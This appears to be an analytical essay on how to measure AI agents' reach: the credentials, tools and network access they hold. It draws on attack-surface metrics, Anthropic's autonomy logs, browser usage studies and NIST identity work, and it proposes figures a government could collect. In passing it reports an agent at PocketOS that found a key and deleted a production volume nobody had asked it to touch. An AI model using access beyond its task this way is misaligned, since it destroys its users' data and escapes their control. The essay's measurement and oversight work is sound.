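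Their method divides the damage each one could cause by the effort needed to access it. For the functions of a mail server, they scored damage at 5 for full control of the machine and 3 for an ordinary user's privileges. They scored effort at 1 for access without logging in and 3 for access after logging in. A function that runs with full control and needs no login therefore contributes 5/1 = 5, while one that runs with a user's privileges and needs a login contributes 3/3 = 1.

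They used this method to compare two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus.

| Part of the attack surface | Courier | Cyrus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Functions | 522.00 | 383.60 |
| Network and local connections | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Files | 72.13 | 66.50 |

The paper's printed counts and weights give about 474 for Courier's functions, not 522, but Courier still scores higher than Cyrus. Courier is more exposed through its functions and files, and Cyrus through its connections. Manadhata and colleagues leave the three scores separate, so an administrator has to decide which matters most.

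They also tested how much the results depended on their choice of weights. Courier had many more functions than Cyrus, and it looked worse under almost any weights. But the weights decided the comparison between two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which had similar numbers of entry and exit points (107 and 109). Wu-FTPD looked worse when the scores for successive levels of privilege were close together, and ProFTPD looked worse when they were far apart.

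Weights for an agent's reach would have the same weakness. The choice of weights could decide which of two agents has the larger reach when they have similar numbers of different pairs. It matters much less when one agent can do everything the other can and more, because that agent has the larger reach whatever the weights.

### From possible to practical reach

Calculating practical reach from possible reach requires estimating, for each pair, the probability that the agent will complete the operation correctly within some limit on time and cost. Practical reach is the set of pairs whose probability is above a chosen threshold, perhaps 90% for routine work or 5% for misuse.

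Suppose Agent B succeeds at 95% of the changes it attempts in its repositories. To change a database, it first has to find the key, which it does in 20% of sessions. It then makes the change correctly half the time. Its chance of correctly changing any one database is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If B tried to change all 42 systems (30 repositories and 12 databases), it would succeed on average at 30 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.10 = 29.7 of them, or about 71%.

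B can be expected to change 1.2 of the 12 databases, not the 8.5 that average alone would suggest. Even 1.2 doesn't describe a typical session well, because all the databases use the same key. In 80% of sessions, B doesn't find the key and can't change any databases, while in the other 20% it changes about six. Over ten independent sessions, its chance of changing a given database at least once would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

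A benchmark average can also mislead because its mix of tasks probably differs from the agent's real work. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agent, running on Opus 4.6, solved 79.1% of ServiceNow tasks but couldn't act as another user through the API, so the average would be far too high for that operation. In Goel's four undefended tests, the share of unsafe runs averaged 82.5% but ranged from 40% to 100%.

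Testing each pair would give better estimates, but Agent B has 84 pairs, so testing each one 20 times would take 1,680 runs. If the repositories are similar, a tester could try a few and use the same estimate for all 30. The databases might need separate tests, especially if some reject changes that others accept.

Frank and Bishop suggested something similar in 1996, when they added weights to the steps by which rights and information spread. They preferred to measure difficulty instead of probability, partly because they thought finding the most probable path would take too long. But if the steps are independent, taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can then find the most probable path quickly.

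The probability of success also differs from the probability of an accident, which depends on how often the agent attempts something nobody requested. If PocketOS had tested how well its agent could delete databases, it would have learned very little about how likely the agent was to try.

### Objections to the calculation

An agent with an open network connection can read a huge number of public web pages, so a complete list of its pairs would be too long to use. A company could shorten the list by leaving out whatever anyone can do without a credential and grouping similar resources. But the total then depends on the grouping. Agent B's 12 databases might contain 300 tables and a million records, and the definition doesn't specify whether to count databases, tables or records. Integration counts have the same problem, as Cloudflare's API showed.

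An administrator can often compare agents' reach without choosing a unit. Courier's connections were a subset of Cyrus's, so Manadhata and colleagues could rank the two on that measure without using weights. Every altered version of Agent B can change only some of what the original could, so the administrator can be sure that each alteration reduced its reach, whether the unit is a database or a record. This doesn't work for comparing Agent A with Agent B, because A can read services that B can't.

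Permissions also change quickly. A token may expire after 15 minutes, and an administrator may log in to a machine for only an hour. Dunagan and colleagues dealt with this by collecting logins over about a week. A company could likewise include every credential and connection available to an agent at any time during a week. This would sometimes overstate the agent's reach, for instance if a token expired on Monday and the network connection it needed opened on Tuesday.

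Unknown secrets are a more serious problem because they make the result too low. If nobody knew about the key in Agent B's repository, the company would calculate that B could change 30 systems instead of 42. Scanning software can find some stored keys, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that none exist. Manadhata and colleagues had a similar problem. They identified connections and files by watching the programs run, and they acknowledge that their measurements may be too low as a result.

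Network limits are more dependable here because they can block the use of keys that nobody knows about. If Agent B can connect only to its repositories, it can't use the database key directly. The company would still have to check for indirect routes, such as an automated workflow that can connect to the databases and that Agent B could change.

The calculation also assumes that the software enforces its own rules. Bishop calls an abstract model "safe" if a right can't spread in it, and a real system "secure" only if the model is safe and the system implements it correctly. A company could make no mistakes in calculating an agent's reach from its settings and still get the wrong answer because of a bug in the sandbox.

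The size of an agent's reach doesn't show how much harm it could do. An agent that can change 30 practice projects has a larger reach than one that can change only the payroll, but most companies would worry more about the second. Weighting operations by the damage they could do helps, though the weights depend on judgement. SpecterOps lets customers mark their most important systems as "Privilege Zones" and look for paths that lead to them. A company could do the same for an agent by naming a few operations that it must never perform, such as deleting the production database or paying a new supplier, and checking whether the agent can reach any of them. Harrison and colleagues asked much the same kind of question when they asked whether a particular right could leak. Answering it doesn't require a unit of counting, and if the answer is yes, an administrator can follow the path back to the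 token or key that makes it possible.

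## Could such a measure be collected for agents in general?

Calculating Agent B's reach requires a list of its credentials, tools and network connections. The lists for all the agents in a country are scattered across laptops, company servers and rented cloud machines that no outsider can inspect. Anyone estimating a national figure has to use indirect evidence, such as AI companies' logs, the accounts employers issue, the traffic websites receive and the files developers publish.

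### What AI developers log

AI developers have the richest records, because their hosted models' tool calls pass through their servers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Claude, and whole sessions from Claude Code, where Anthropic can see what came before and after each call.

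For each sampled call, Claude read the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, then scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent was following explicit instructions. Anthropic didn't define each level strictly, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency averaged 2.2 and 7.7. A financial regulator might give unsupervised trading a higher risk score.

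Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring human approval. It classified 73% as involving a person in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

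Even a 0.8% rate of irreversible calls could affect many sessions, because agents make many calls. If an agent made 45 calls in a session, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, it would do something irreversible in about 30% of sessions. The true share is probably lower, since irreversible actions presumably cluster in certain agents, like those that write to customers. Anthropic couldn't check this, because it has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions.

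In the Claude Code data, when Claude Code stopped by itself, it was asking for missing credentials, tokens or access in 12% of cases and for approval or confirmation in another 11%. So a lack of access holds agents up fairly often, at least in programming. But the 12% figure leaves out agents that find a key and use it without asking, as the one at PocketOS did.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Because this growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also trusting the agent with more.

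These records have large gaps. They cover only one company's models, in a period that ended in early 2026. Anthropic can't see whether a person later reviews an agent's work or whether a trade went through. It suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. It also leaves out groups of actions that only a few customers perform, which could include some of the most dangerous. Most importantly, the records cover agents' actions rather than everything their credentials let them reach, so PocketOS's agent might have looked harmless in such data before it deleted the volume.

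A company also chooses which questions to answer. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but focused on other questions, including whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work. An outsider who wanted the 0.8% figure every quarter would depend on Anthropic's willingness to keep producing it.

Some usage records are public, though. GitHub runs coding agents in its own cloud, and anyone can read their logs on public projects. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 of these sessions from 40,565 projects. In SWE-chat, whose developers volunteered their sessions, shell tools made up 45.9% of tool calls. They made up 37.4% of the 28.5 million calls in *AgentLogs*, so heavy shell use is not limited to volunteers.

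The same dataset shows how an activity count can mislead. Sessions jumped in late November 2025, mostly because GitHub seems to have briefly recorded code review requests as agent sessions. They later peaked at about 3,000 a day in April 2026 and fell to about 840 a day by September. Developers may have lost interest in agents or moved to agents on their own machines, which the dataset doesn't cover.

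### Sites visited and tasks done

Perplexity's records of its Comet browser come closer to showing what people use a general tool for. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), by researchers at Perplexity and Harvard, randomly sampled 100,000 people who used Comet's agent between July 9 and October 22, 2025. A classifier sorted their requests into 90 tasks, and the researchers recorded the website where the agent worked. They counted a request only if the agent controlled the browser or acted on an outside application, so web searches alone didn't qualify.

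Google Docs and its related programs received 12% of requests, email services 11%, LinkedIn 9%, YouTube 7% and Amazon 3.5%. The 16 sites or groups of sites that each received more than 1% together account for about 64%. Several of the biggest, including Google Docs, Gmail and GitHub, have integrations, so an integration count already includes them.

The other 36% of requests went to sites that each received 1% or less. The spread depends on the job. The top five sites received 97% of requests for videos but only 28% of requests for managing accounts. Account management includes registering, logging in and changing settings, often on small sites that probably have no integration. A browser may therefore extend agents' reach most in jobs that can change an account.

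But the study doesn't cover the permissions the agent had. Suppose a user asks Comet to find an email from a landlord. The researchers would record a search on an email site, although the logged-in session might also let the agent send messages, empty the inbox or reset the user's passwords on other sites. The entry would look the same even if the user also administered a company's email system.

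The study also leaves out business customers, government users and private browsing. It excludes requests that triggered several browser-control or connector calls. These were rare, according to the researchers, but might include some of the more complicated jobs. Because Comet was new, its users were probably more interested in technology than most people.

### Accounts, tokens and surveys

A company's identity system records which accounts and tokens it has issued and what each one permits. This record is the indicator closest to possible reach. If every agent had its own account, an administrator could list the agents and their permissions in an afternoon.

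Many agents don't have their own accounts. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on comments from industry, people commonly let agents use their personal or work credentials, so the company's records show only an employee. Agents on employees' own machines are hard to register centrally, and an API key doesn't prove who is using it. A count of agent accounts would therefore be too low, perhaps by a wide margin.

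The number of accounts can also be a poor guide to the number of agents. In the GitHub data, Richards and colleagues found that three accounts, one each for Copilot, Claude and Codex, performed 99.8% of 554,496 runs. Conversely, a company that gave every short-lived agent a new identity could create thousands of identities in a week. Some large organisations couldn't supply a total. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), an official, Doug Cossa, says that the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing agents' identities.

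Surveys could fill some of the gap by asking employers what they let agents do, but so far they have produced little about permissions. TinyFish cites a report from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. The report puts the number of agents in US and UK corporations at three million and calls 53% of them "ungoverned", a label that could cover both a forgotten experiment and an agent that can edit the payroll. Stein mentions a survey of 306 people who implement agents, which found that most deployments handled tasks with few steps. Stein also warns that surveys of users often fail to separate agents from chatbots.

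Respondents can report only what they know. Before the deletion, Crane would presumably have told a surveyor that PocketOS's token was for managing web domains.

### Default settings

Default permissions are easy to collect because companies publish them in their documentation and sometimes in their code. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Codex runs its shell in a sandbox, and GitHub's cloud agent starts every session in a new one. A researcher could record these settings at each release and quickly notice if a company loosened them.

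But people change their approval settings. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, which suggests they were still watching. Watching works when an agent drifts off course over ten minutes, but it works less well when a deletion takes one request.

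### Traffic and instruction files

Websites, payment companies and network operators such as Cloudflare see the agents that reach them, whatever tools those agents use. Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all financial transactions, which would measure their effects more directly than any count of tools. A service's operator also knows what each account is allowed to do, so a bank could in principle report how many customers let agents make payments.

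Anyone collecting such a measure would first have to identify the agents. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions point out that companies designed bot detection mainly to block automation, not to confirm that a user authorised an agent. Traffic figures would therefore miss agents that pass for people. They would also rise if more agents began signing their requests, even if agent activity stayed the same.

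Stein suggests tracking general-purpose tools by looking at skills and at AGENTS.md files, which are instructions that developers leave in a project for coding agents. A skill for filing a tax return through a government website shows both the task and the site, unlike a download of a browser server. Many skills are public and specific to one trade.

Stein proposes this as future work. An agent can write a skill in minutes, so registries may fill with skills that nobody uses. Companies may also keep their most valuable skills private. A skill contains the steps of a job but usually not the login it requires. Researchers could use the GitHub logs to check how informative such files are, because the logs often show the instructions next to the commands the agent ran. Richards and colleagues caution that the instructions may be hard to extract reliably.

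### Official work on agent identity

NIST has done much of the official work on this subject through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how organisations should identify agents, limit their permissions, log their actions and connect each agent to the person who authorised it. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports over 600 formal responses. NIST also ran a separate inquiry into agent security, in which Okta, Cloudflare and others favoured unique credentials for agents, narrow permissions and very fast revocation, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

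In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The identity project is at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") lists it as still soliciting comments.

This work could make it possible to count agents, but it would not produce statistics directly. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples, and the first stage leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones websites find hardest to identify. One standard under consideration automates the creation, updating and removal of identities across a company's systems, so a company that used it for agents would have an up-to-date list of them. Booth and colleagues also want logs to link each action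 to the agent that took it. Somebody would still have to ask companies for their totals, and the concept paper contains no plan to do that.

### How the indicators compare

| Indicator | Coverage | Timeliness | Openness | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration counts | Public integrations; no built-in shells or private tools | Sometimes months ahead of major products | Open | Publish many near-identical tools |
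| AI developers' usage records | Everything one company's models are asked to do | Immediate for the company, occasional for others | Mostly closed | Choose favourable categories or dates |
| Accounts and tokens | Agents with their own logins | Immediate inside a company | Closed | Let agents share employees' logins |
| Surveys | Whatever respondents know about | Months late | Summaries only | Give flattering answers |
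| Default settings | Users who keep the defaults | Day of release | Open | Set strict defaults that are easy to switch off |
| Agent traffic | Agents that a site recognises | Immediate for the site | Mostly closed | Have agents pose as people |
| Skills and instruction files | Published workflows | Probably similar to integration counts | Open | Generate thousands of unused skills |

The open indicators describe tools and settings, while the closed ones describe permissions. Of these, only the account records include permissions that agents have never used. A researcher without special access can therefore learn a lot about what developers build but much less about what agents are allowed to do.

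The main argument for continuing to count integrations is that companies have little reason to publish data about credentials and some good reasons not to. A list of firms whose agents have permanent tokens for live databases would help an attacker choose a target, and it might alarm customers or interest a regulator. An AI developer that published too much about its customers' agents could lose those customers.

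Integration counts can be collected without any company's cooperation, and in the trial with the Bank of England they showed a rapid increase in public servers that can make payments. Stein's download data also show that tools able to change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months. Downloads can be roughly located too, with about half coming from the United States, although the registry behind that figure has mostly Western users. Stein recommends monitoring tools early, while the questions are still open-ended, and later using surveys, interviews and usage data for more detail.

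Regulators might rely on a number that is easy to collect instead of one that is harder to collect. A regulator who saw few payroll integrations might relax while agents edited payrolls through a browser. A low count is therefore poor evidence that agents aren't doing that kind of work, though a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate.

### What a government could ask for

A government or researcher could learn a good deal from five figures, each covering the same three months:

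1. The share of agent sessions with a shell, browser or screen control, and the share with unrestricted network access.
2. The share in which the agent used its own account, and the share in which it used a person's.
3. The share in which the agent's credentials allowed it to pay a new recipient, delete live data or change somebody's access rights.
4. The share of those credentials that stay valid for more than a day.
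5. The share of sessions without approval prompts, and the number of hard-to-reverse actions of each type.

AI developers could supply much of the first and last figures, and large employers could supply the other three. Nobody would have to hand over a key or name a system. A statistics office could collect the answers confidentially and publish only totals.

The request would have to define "session", because researchers use the word differently. Richards and colleagues use "task" for what most studies call a session, and their 363,624 tasks contain 635,886 sessions by their own definition. Without a shared definition, two companies with identical agents could report very different numbers.

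Asking for irreversible actions to be broken down by type avoids a dispute over which actions qualify. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents' mistakes, rates actions from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion. Deleting something that can be restored scores 0.70, sending an email 0.80 and completing a payment 0.90. A cut-off of 0.85 would exclude the customer emails that Anthropic counts as irreversible. The scores depend on the service, and the paper advises changing them where backups or approval steps exist. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume might have scored close to 1 in April and 0.70 after Railway added its 48-hour delay.

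The third figure is the hardest to produce because it requires tracing what each credential gives access to. An employer could do this for a random sample of sessions. If agents had one of the three dangerous permissions in 20% of all sessions, a sample of 200 would usually estimate that share to within about 5.5 percentage points. But if only one session in a thousand had such access, the sample would have an 82% chance of containing none. It would be better to ask the services about such rare cases. A payroll provider can look up every token that allows changes to bank details, although it may not know which of them an agent is using.
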